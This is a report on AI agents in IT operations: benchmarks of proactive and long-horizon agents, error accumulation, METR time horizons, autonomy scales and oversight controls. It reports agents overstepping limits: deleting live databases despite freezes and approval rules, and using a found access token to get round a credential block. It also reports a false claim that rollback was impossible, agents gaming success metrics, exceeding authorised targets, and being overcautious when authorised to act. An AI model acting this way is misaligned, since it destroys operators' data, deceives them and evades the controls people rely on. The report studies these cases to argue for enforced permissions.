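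Every PROBE case contains an obstacle, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. An agent that always assumed something was wrong would not be penalized for it. In the false-alarm calculation, the same agent would be wrong 99,990 times a day. Pasternak and colleagues say that deciding when to act remains an unsolved problem. They also assume that a single action resolves each problem, which would not be true of many outages.

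Proactivity-Gym, a benchmark by Oh and colleagues, tests timing. It simulates seven to ten days of a user's life in ten scenarios, with three versions of the user who want different amounts of initiative from the agent. Events depend on what the agent did earlier. In some cases the best choice is to do nothing, because the problem has gone away or someone has already solved it.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and different agent software. They measured the quality of the work, its timing (whether the agent did urgent work first and put off competing work) and its depth (whether the agent went as far as the user wanted in preparing, suggesting or carrying out a task). Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for quality. It got the timing right in 51.7% of cases and the depth right in 52.4%. Every other model averaged below 20% on timing.

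Across all combinations, the models picked the right task to do immediately 44% of the time, but explicitly deferred the competing one only 11% of the time. A monitoring agent that fails to postpone less urgent work might start a long capacity review during an outage and slow down the engineers' queries. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. When Oh and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason, the quality of its work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its choice of depth hardly improved.

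Agents were often too cautious as well as too bold. When users had told them to carry out a task without asking, they made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. An operator who authorises an agent to restart a failing service at night could therefore find in the morning that the agent only proposed the restart and the service is still down.

The benchmark also used other language models to rate how far a user would trust each agent, but they largely overlooked overstepping. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence, although it chose the wrong depth nearly half the time. The 30 people in the accompanying study were much stricter and lost trust after a single overstep, even though the agent did the task correctly.

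In one sequence, the agent respected the user's wishes, overstepped once and then respected them again. Average trust started at 4.43 out of 5 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as appropriate.

A company that relied on automated judges to evaluate its monitoring agent could miss cases where the agent overstepped its permissions, the behaviour most likely to make engineers switch it off. The company could instead count oversteps directly by comparing the agent's action log with its written permissions. In a live system, it could also enforce those permissions in software, as in the Greek grid assistant, so that the agent does not have to judge how far it may go.

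## Agents that plan over long horizons

A long-range planning agent takes on work such as moving the payment service to a new database, which may take six weeks. A poor choice in the first week may cause no trouble until the last, whereas a monitoring agent that restarts a service can usually find out within minutes whether the restart worked. The planning agent also looks things up and watches for problems, as the other two kinds of agent do, but it has to keep its steps consistent with one another for far longer.

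### Four meanings of "long"

Companies describe their agents as long-running, long-horizon or able to complete long tasks. These phrases can refer to at least four different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent considers the consequences of a step | Ten weeks, to the end of the holiday sales |
| Running time | How long the agent's work lasts by the clock | Six weeks, much of it spent waiting for data to copy |
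| Number of steps | How many queries and actions the agent carries out | 500 |
| Task length | How long a skilled person would need for the same work | 60 working hours |

A system can plan far ahead without running for long or taking many steps. For example, a scheduling program might draw up a wind farm's maintenance plan for the next year in ten minutes. An agent can also take many steps without planning ahead, as when it restarts 500 servers one after another.

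Running time is a poor guide to an agent's ability, because better agents often finish sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

The best-known measure of task length is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is easy to confuse with the planning horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

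METR also excludes work that anyone could split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Restarting the 500 servers would be a short task by this rule, however many steps it took. The database move is a long task, because what the agent learns while copying the data affects how it should switch the traffic.

### From a goal to a revised plan

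The agent starts with a goal, which has to include the limits as well as the result. The payments team might ask it to move all orders to the new database before the holiday sales, without losing any orders and while keeping 99% of payment calls under half a second.

The agent then breaks the goal into steps and works out which depend on which. It could copy the existing orders, write new orders to both databases, compare the two, and send 1% of reads to the new database, then 10%, then all. It would retire the old database only after the sales. The comparison can't start until the copy has finished, and no reads should move until the comparison shows no differences.

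A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and six weeks of telemetry will not fit. The agent therefore needs a memory outside the model that stores the steps it has completed, its decisions and the reasons for them, and the facts the plan relies on. It also saves checkpoints of its state so that it can resume after a crash or a wait for approval. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo changes to the payment database, so the plan needs a separate rollback for each change to the live system.

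*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that combines most of these parts and runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last, but this software has the model write a complete plan first, stating what each step needs and produces. Operators can edit or reject individual steps before any of them runs. If a step fails, the software retries it a limited number of times, revises the plan, or selects tools for the job again. The facility's policy requires a person to approve any step that writes to the accelerator's controls.

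Hellert and colleagues argue that agents without an overall plan can lose track of the objective, miss dependencies and let early errors spread. But planning everything at the start also has a weakness, because the agent knows least then. It may discover only in the third week that the refund service writes directly to the old database. A plan for the database move should probably be detailed for the next few days and rough after that, and it should be revised at set events, such as a failed comparison or a change to the date of the sales. If the agent revised the plan after every small surprise, it could spend much of its time undoing its own work.

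#### How far ahead to look

The right planning horizon depends on how long the slowest step takes. In capacity planning, that is often the delivery of new equipment. Suppose the payment servers are 60% busy, the load grows by 3% a week, and the service becomes unreliable at 85%. They will reach that limit in about 12 weeks. If new servers take 12 weeks to arrive, the team has to order them now, even though the current ones still have spare capacity. An agent that looks only four weeks ahead would forecast the shortage eight weeks too late to prevent it.

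Spacecraft planners have to account for steps that use the same resources. In Baker and Phillips's example, controllers send a spacecraft with little autonomy a detailed list of steps: move to a point, rotate, take a set number of images, turn the solar panels to the Sun, charge the batteries, aim the antenna and send the data. A more autonomous spacecraft would receive only the goal and work out the list itself. Each image uses power and storage, so the planner has to leave enough of both for later steps.

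Planning software for spacecraft is much older than language models. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) describes earlier systems that generated tasks and re-planned successfully in controlled cases, but engineers had to write a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings by hand. Maranto instead tested a language model on a simulated mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus in the game *Kerbal Space Program*. The language model planned less well as the mission grew more complex, although better prompts and a careful choice of how much authority to give the agent helped. The models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. One of the three test scenarios is still worth copying because it set a goal that the spacecraft could not achieve, which tests whether a planner recognises when to stop.

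When a schedule has many numerical limits, an agent can call an optimisation program instead of doing all the planning with its language model. Rojas and colleagues found this far more effective for charging electric cars. The language model must still turn the team's goal into limits the program can use, and detect when those limits change.

### How errors accumulate

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for an agent that gets 99% of steps right, first with no errors corrected and then with nine in ten corrected, which lowers the rate of uncorrected errors from 1% to 0.1%.

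| Steps | Success without repairs | Success if nine in ten errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Without repairs, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. When nine in ten errors are caught and repaired, it falls to one half after 693 steps, about ten times as many. Even then, nearly four in ten database moves of 500 steps would fail. For nine in ten of these moves to succeed, the agent could make no more than one lasting error in about 4,700 steps.

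The calculation fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for a single step. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors. If the agent wrongly treats the new database as storing local times, it will make the same mistake in the copy, the comparison and the reports.

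In METR's tests, GPT-5's success rate varied widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times, instead of about two-thirds.

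Errors that cluster in this way change the forecast a great deal. If an agent misunderstands one database move in ten, gets 10% of the steps in that move wrong, and makes no errors in the other nine, its average error rate is still 1% per step. Yet it completes 90% of its 500-step moves, instead of the 0.7% expected if errors were independent. The failures are also harder to correct, because retrying will not help an agent that has misunderstood the job, and an agent that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding in the check.

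The 61% figure therefore depends on checks that can fail independently of the agent. One example is an ordinary program that compares the number of orders in the two databases. It would not repeat the agent's mistake about time zones, but it would catch that mistake only if it also compared the times.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR first has skilled contractors attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success to the human times. In its simplest form the curve is

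*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The estimates have grown quickly in 2026:

| Reported | Model | Task length at 50% success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
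| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks could reliably measure |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Human times are mostly estimates |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the February figures from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by March that this was much too conservative. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports the Mythos figure, extrapolated the trend to week-long tasks by late 2026, which agents have now reached, and month-long tasks by mid-2027.

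The latest row reflects METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's first study found a doubling time of seven months between 2019 and 2025.

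#### What the figures leave uncertain

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, an estimate of 40 hours could become as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

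Averaging only the successful human attempts also makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, because it leaves out the people who gave up. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Equal multiples of an agent's time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A buyer comparing two agents should look at how each performs on tasks of the length it will face.

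For operations work, the 50% threshold is a larger problem. Few companies would let an agent move a payment database if it had an even chance of failing. If errors came at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. GPT-5's uneven results suggest that real errors don't follow such a simple pattern, so these figures only illustrate how fast the usable task length could shrink as the required success rate rises. METR publishes 80% time horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring those would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

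METR's tasks are also tidier than most operations work. They mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times represent how long the tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An engineer who had run the payment service for years might finish the same work much faster, and would know undocumented details about the service.

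The November update added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on judgement tasks too. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

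Some parts of planning resemble these judgement tasks more than coding. A test can confirm that the agent copied every order, but on the first day nobody can know whether the weeks before the holiday sales were a good time for the move.

### Performance at work

Companies have begun to publish results from agents doing the companies' everyday work. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set.

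In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap at 80% success from internal data that OpenAI and Google have published. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that Naam puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

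Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can score. His ratios are uncertain because he had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated them from scores on a different index. Staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal figures. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, an operator who relied on METR's figures would expect agents to manage tasks three or four times longer than they could.

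Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can stay coherent over a longer period by having it run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, all of which are easy on any given day. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed badly. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules, or became absorbed in irrelevant problems from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

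Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In the second phase, reported that December, newer models and better tools nearly eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Operations teams already have procedures of this kind in their runbooks. Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced both sets of results, so the results are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

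### How long plans go wrong

A plan can fail even if the agent carries out every step correctly, because the facts it relied on have changed. For example, an agent planning to retire an old database may confirm in the first week that only the payment service uses it. If another team connects a reporting tool two weeks later, retiring the database breaks the reports. In Vending-Bench, some agents assumed that stock had arrived because the delivery date had come. An agent can guard against this by storing each assumption with the date and the query that confirmed it, then running the query again just before any step that depends on it. Checking everything constantly would use a lot of resources, so it makes sense to concentrate on steps that are hard to undo.

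Agents can also drift from the goal. To save space, an agent usually condenses its history into summaries, and each summary may leave something out. If the third summary omits "lose no orders", the agent could skip a few thousand damaged records to meet the deadline. Every later step would then look reasonable because it would serve the goal as now written in the agent's notes. Keeping the goal's original wording where the agent can read but not edit it would help, as would regularly comparing the current plan with that wording.

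Early choices may leave no good options later. Suppose ten turbines at a wind farm need work before winter, and two of them require a hired crane. An agent that prioritizes quick progress might finish the eight easy turbines first and leave the crane work until November, when storms could prevent it. Each choice would have been sensible for a planner that looked only a week ahead, but the crane work should be scheduled early. In the database move, the agent should retire the old database last, because nobody can undo that step. In both cases the agent has to value keeping options open, and a measure of progress such as "eight of ten turbines complete" gives it no credit for doing so.

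The last kind of failure is gaming the measure of success. An agent could keep 99% of payment calls under half a second by cutting off slow calls early, so that customers get a quick error instead of a slow payment. It could also report no differences between the databases after comparing only the orders that copied successfully. Long-range planning agents are especially prone to this because their real goal may be months away, and teams have to judge them by substitute measures until then.

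Agents may be more likely to cheat when they can't reach a goal honestly. OpenAI found that, on hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A team could test a planning agent by giving it a deadline it can't meet and checking whether it reports the problem or pretends to have succeeded.

To catch cheating in its own tests, METR searches the runs for suspicious behaviour both automatically and by hand, and several people review what it finds before it finalises the scores. A team running a single database migration could also guard against cheating by choosing a measure that the agent cannot change. For payments, the bank's record of completed transactions would be a good choice, because a call that the agent cut off would not appear in it.

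## Do the three kinds correspond to levels of autonomy?

Agents that answer queries, agents that monitor and agents that plan ahead can look like three rungs of one ladder. If they were, a company could tell from an agent's kind how closely to supervise it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The kinds form an order: query-answering, then monitoring, then long-range planning.
2. Each later kind needs less human input.
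3. Less human input means a higher autonomy level.
4. An agent's kind therefore fixes its autonomy level, and with it the oversight the agent needs.

### The case for a ladder

Products have developed in roughly this order. Coding assistants first completed lines as a developer typed, and later took on whole tasks when asked. Bui and Evangelopoulos point to newer products, including Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines and Jules Scheduled Tasks, that also start work on a schedule or in response to events such as a change to the code. They say the next generation should both notice problems unprompted and work over long horizons.

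Companies also have practical reasons to give proactive and long-range planning agents more authority. An agent that starts work at 3 a.m. is much less useful if it has to wait until 9 a.m. for someone to approve the repair. At five minutes per approval, approving every step of a 500-step database migration would take about 42 hours, when a skilled person could do the whole migration in 60 hours.

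An agent's kind is a reasonable first guess at its authority, but there is little evidence on how often the guess is right. The only two systems with write access in the audit by Zhao and colleagues were Nissist, which waits for an engineer's question, and STRATUS, which does not. Two systems are too few to establish a pattern, but these two do not support the idea that the three kinds correspond to increasing levels of autonomy.

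### Four hard cases

Four imagined systems test the argument better than typical products do:

- A repair agent, which an engineer tells to "fix the outage" and gives full administrator rights.
- An alert-only monitor, which watches the payment service day and night and can do nothing except message the engineer on call.
- A capacity planner, which writes a plan for next year's servers when the team asks for one, but orders and installs nothing.
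- A plain autoscaler, which follows the current load instead of a forecast.

Some people would not call the autoscaler an agent, because it follows a fixed rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts rule-based automation among AI agents, since it also acts, observes the result and repeats.

#### Whether the kinds form an order

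The definitions of the three kinds are not enough to rank them by autonomy, because the kinds differ in both trigger and planning horizon. The capacity planner works to a one-year horizon but runs only on request. The autoscaler starts by itself and responds only to the current load. Either could rank higher, depending on whether trigger or horizon counts for more.

Agents can be ranked consistently by what triggers them, from requests at the bottom to the agent's own reviews at the top, but long-range planning does not fit into that ranking.

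#### Whether later kinds need less human input

The repair agent needs only one sentence from a person, while the capacity planner needs a budget, a growth forecast and a list of constraints, and people still have to place every order afterwards.

The alert-only monitor needs nobody to start it, but someone has to deal with each message it sends. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, even a well-filtered detector produced about 59 alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take engineers nearly five hours a day. The monitor is supposed to be more independent than the repair agent, but it takes up far more of their time.

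A person has to notice an outage before asking a repair agent to fix it, whereas a monitoring agent detects the outage itself. Monitoring agents therefore need less human input before the work starts. This does not mean that they need less once it has started, which is when an agent can do damage.

#### Whether less input means more autonomy

On Feng and colleagues' scale, agents that need less human input rank as more autonomous almost by definition, because the scale ranks agents by the role left to the user. This does not hold on scales that rank agents by authority. The autoscaler and the alert-only monitor may both run for months without human input, but only the autoscaler can change the live system, so Zhao and colleagues' scale would put them at opposite ends.

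People may give an agent little input either because the company has removed the approval gate or because the agent never does anything that needs approval. The number of hours people spend on the agent does not show which reason applies.

### Damage by agents that a person had started

An agent's kind does not determine how much oversight it needs. Several agents that work only on request, the kind that would seem to need the least, have destroyed live systems since 2025.

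In July of that year the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from written descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on changes was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Apparently no software enforced either rule. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

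The next case is disputed. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use to review their costs. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

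Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, making this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

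Amazon's distinction depends on what autonomy means. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, it means what an agent may do without a new human decision, and by that definition a mistake in access control is also a mistake about autonomy. Amazon is right that an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the environment, but only if somebody had written the deletion into it. Kiro selected the deletion as the remedy.

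*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a simpler mistake. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete. It removed the network, the services and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from Amazon's support staff. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but Grigorev had let it carry out the changes from start to finish.

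In April 2026 an agent caused similar damage during a task that should not have touched a live system. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had given it a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy used for practice. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* recounts that when a credential did not match, the agent searched for a way round the problem instead of asking. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of the backups. The hosting company, Railway, eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's own blog.

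| Incident | Access the agent had | Why approval did not prevent the damage | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database, although the agent was doing development work | The approval rule was only an instruction to the agent | Replit separated development from live databases, improved rollback and began work on a planning-only mode |
| Kiro | The engineer's permissions, which were too broad | No second person had to approve | Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems |
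| Grigorev's website | The live network, services and database | The engineer had handed over the whole process | Grigorev urged other developers to build in safeguards |
| PocketOS | Everything in the company's Railway account | Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately | Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours |

Permissions and approval steps failed in all four cases. How the agent was triggered doesn't explain any of these failures. For example, a monitoring agent that found the same Railway token could have deleted the same database. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, and its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Either measure could have protected PocketOS without any change to the agent.

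Such accidents still happen with more capable models. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, working with unrestricted permissions, mistook a live database for a test one in July. Backups restored only part of the data. In the bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol, caused more than $10,000 of damage when asked only to reboot a server. This is one user's account.

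*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. The count can't be converted to an accident rate without the number of agents in use. The four incidents also don't suggest that agents started by people are more dangerous than monitoring agents, since coding agents mostly work on request and most of their accidents will therefore begin with one. The incidents do show that waiting for a request doesn't make an agent safe enough to need little oversight.

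These coding agents count as query-answering agents, even though they changed things, because they worked only when a person asked. Someone who thinks the three kinds correspond to levels of autonomy might object that write access puts them in a different kind. But that would make authority part of how the kinds are defined, so it would be circular to then argue that the two are connected.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

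*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from ExxonMobil that uses two scales instead of one. It rates what an agent can do (capability) from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do (permission) from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do | What people do at this permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
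| 1 | Recognise patterns or return simple results when called | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it | Do the work, with the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, but not act | Give instructions, decide and act |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Carry out several steps, if people approve them or can reverse or mitigate them | Supervise |
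| 4 | Work out and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with some actions possibly irreversible | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

Like the ladder, the capability scale begins with systems that wait for a call, but the two differ after that. Continuous monitoring appears only at C5, above open-ended planning. Yet one of the examples of C2 is predictive maintenance, a typical job for a monitoring agent.

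To assign a permission level, reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets an upper limit. A C3 system, for instance, can have at most A3. They then consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. ExxonMobil judges these risks with its existing risk questionnaires, so reviewers do not have to learn a new process.

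One of the company's agents looks for gaps in drilling sensor data. When an engineer asks it to "find and fix data gaps", one component finds a gap, another reads the logs to establish the cause, and a third runs a job to fill it. Each component rates C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it turns a goal into a series of tasks for its components. It is still a query-answering agent because a request triggers it, so a buyer who judged autonomy by kind of agent would rank it lowest.

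ExxonMobil holds this agent at A3, one level below its limit, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues say A3 is acceptable because staff can check the output against the original data, each component reasons for only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. Reversibility may be the weakest of these reasons because, as they also warn, a bad repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing, and then nobody would know to reverse it.

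ExxonMobil restricts another system more tightly. It helps engineers with around 20,000 oil-field reports a year and has a capability rating of C3, but may only give advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers who install equipment of the wrong size in a well cannot undo the mistake. The company could raise or lower either system's permissions without rating its capability again.

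#### Advice above action

ExxonMobil's permission scale is unusual because it ranks carrying out a task on request (A1) below giving advice (A2). Zhao and colleagues put advice near the bottom of their scale and carrying out approved changes higher, at L3. An agent that restarts one server whenever an engineer tells it to would be at the lowest level on ExxonMobil's scale and the second highest on Zhao and colleagues' scale.

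Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake at A1 affects only one request and the requester can correct it, whereas bad advice can distort people's decisions. Amazon's account of the retail outage, in which an engineer followed a tool's advice from an outdated wiki, supports their concern about advice. The PocketOS deletion is evidence against their view of single requests, because one call to Railway removed the live database and Crane needed Railway's help to recover it. A1 is therefore low-risk only if the task has tight limits. Without them, a reviewer who lowered an agent from A2 to A1 for safety could replace an agent that advises with one that acts.

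Another difficulty is that the autoscaler has hardly any capability, so the framework would restrict it to A1, where agents act only when a person calls them. In practice, it acts all day within limits that people set in advance, which is much closer to A4. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their upper limits on autonomy don't allow for this.

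### Trigger, horizon and authority

Operators could instead describe each agent by its trigger, its planning horizon and its authority, without combining them into one level.

| System | Trigger | Planning horizon | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | Request | Until the outage ends | Any change an administrator could make |
| Alert-only monitor | Event | Minutes | Read telemetry and send messages |
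| Capacity planner | Request | A year | Read data and write a plan |
| Autoscaler | Event | Current load only | Add or remove servers, up to a set number |
| ExxonMobil's data agent | Request | One repair | Run consequential repairs after approval |

A company can change any one of these without changing the others. If it lets the capacity planner order servers worth up to $10,000, only the planner's authority changes. If it connects the repair agent to an alarm, only the trigger changes, though the agent may now start when nobody is watching.

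Authority is the hardest of the three to describe accurately. Before the accident, PocketOS would probably have written "staging only" for its agent, but a token in an unrelated file gave the agent access to the whole account. Lemkin's agent was told to wait for approval, but it could change the live database without approval. An operator needs to record both what the agent is allowed to do and what its credentials and software let it do. Any difference is a fault to correct before the agent starts work.

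The next table places the three kinds and the four hard cases on four scales. The placements are based on each scale's definitions, not on published ratings, so some are debatable.

| System | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Zhao and colleagues (L0 to L4) | Zheng and colleagues (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-answering agents | 2 to 10 | 1 to 5 | L1 to L4, or beyond the scale | A1 to A4 |
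| Monitoring agents | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | L0 to L4, or beyond the scale | A2 to A5 |
| Long-range planning agents | 2 to 10 | 1 to 5 | L1 to L4, or beyond the scale | A2 to A5 |
| Repair agent | 7, if it reports what it did | 5 | Beyond the scale, as it may take irreversible actions | A4, but without the limits that A4 requires |
| Alert-only monitor | 1 | 1 | L0 | A2 is closest |
| Capacity planner | 4 | 3 for writing the plan, 1 for adding the servers | L1, or L2 if it chooses its own queries | A2 |
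| Autoscaler | 8 | 5 | L4 | A4 by what it does, A1 by its capability |

Agents of each kind can fall nearly anywhere on every scale, so knowing an agent's kind hardly narrows down its level. The alert-only monitor and the autoscaler both watch a system and start without being prompted, yet they are far apart on all four scales.

Agents with similar levels of autonomy can also differ in how much damage they could do. The repair agent and the autoscaler have the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale and are one level apart on Sheridan and Verplank's. But the repair agent could delete the payment database, while the autoscaler can only run too many servers or too few. The authority column in the earlier table shows this difference.

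#### Whether three labels are enough

One argument for the three labels is that they are much easier to use than three coordinates. Four triggers, four ranges of planning horizon and five grades of authority would give 80 possible descriptions. Zheng and colleagues favour a few intuitive levels because engineers, lawyers and risk staff all have to apply them, and might ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. They have not yet studied how much people's judgements vary when assigning the levels, so it is unclear how consistent even a simple scale would be.

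The labels are still useful. A buyer who hears "monitoring agent" knows to ask about false alarms, and one who hears "long-range planning agent" knows to ask how it checks old assumptions. The labels mainly leave out what the agent is allowed to do, which can be added in a few words. "Monitoring agent, alerts only" and "monitoring agent, may restart the payment service once" are still short enough for a contract or a risk review. Under this practice, PocketOS would have had to write "query-answering agent, can delete anything in our Railway account", and someone would probably have objected.

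## The oversight each level needs

The more an agent is allowed to change, the more damage it can do, so operators can choose controls based on its authority, whether it is a reactive, proactive or long-range planning agent. An agent that only advises needs controls on the quality of its advice. Once it can change the live system, it also needs limits on its actions and a tested way to undo them.

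### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues turn this idea into an *assurance contract*, which lists an agent's obligations at each of four levels of authority. A copilot finds and summarises information, and an analyst investigates on its own. A planner-executor drafts changes and carries out approved ones. A closed-loop controller detects, decides, acts and checks the result without human involvement.

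| | Copilot | Analyst | Planner-executor | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Query telemetry and run diagnostic tools | Draft changes and carry out approved, safe ones | Read continuously and act within narrow limits |
| Required evidence | Sources, with dates where available | Queries, competing explanations, checks for contradictions | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, proof that rollback is ready | A continuous record of what triggered each action and whether the system recovered |
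| Gates | Remove secrets, require citations, limit the rate of requests | Stopping rules, escalation, no unsupervised changes | Policy and safety checks, approval, rollback conditions | Strict limits on actions, constant monitoring, automatic rollback |
| Rollout and audit | Keep the evidence | Report the findings and the discarded explanations | Change in stages, sign the record, watch afterwards | Sign every action, audit repeated actions on a schedule |
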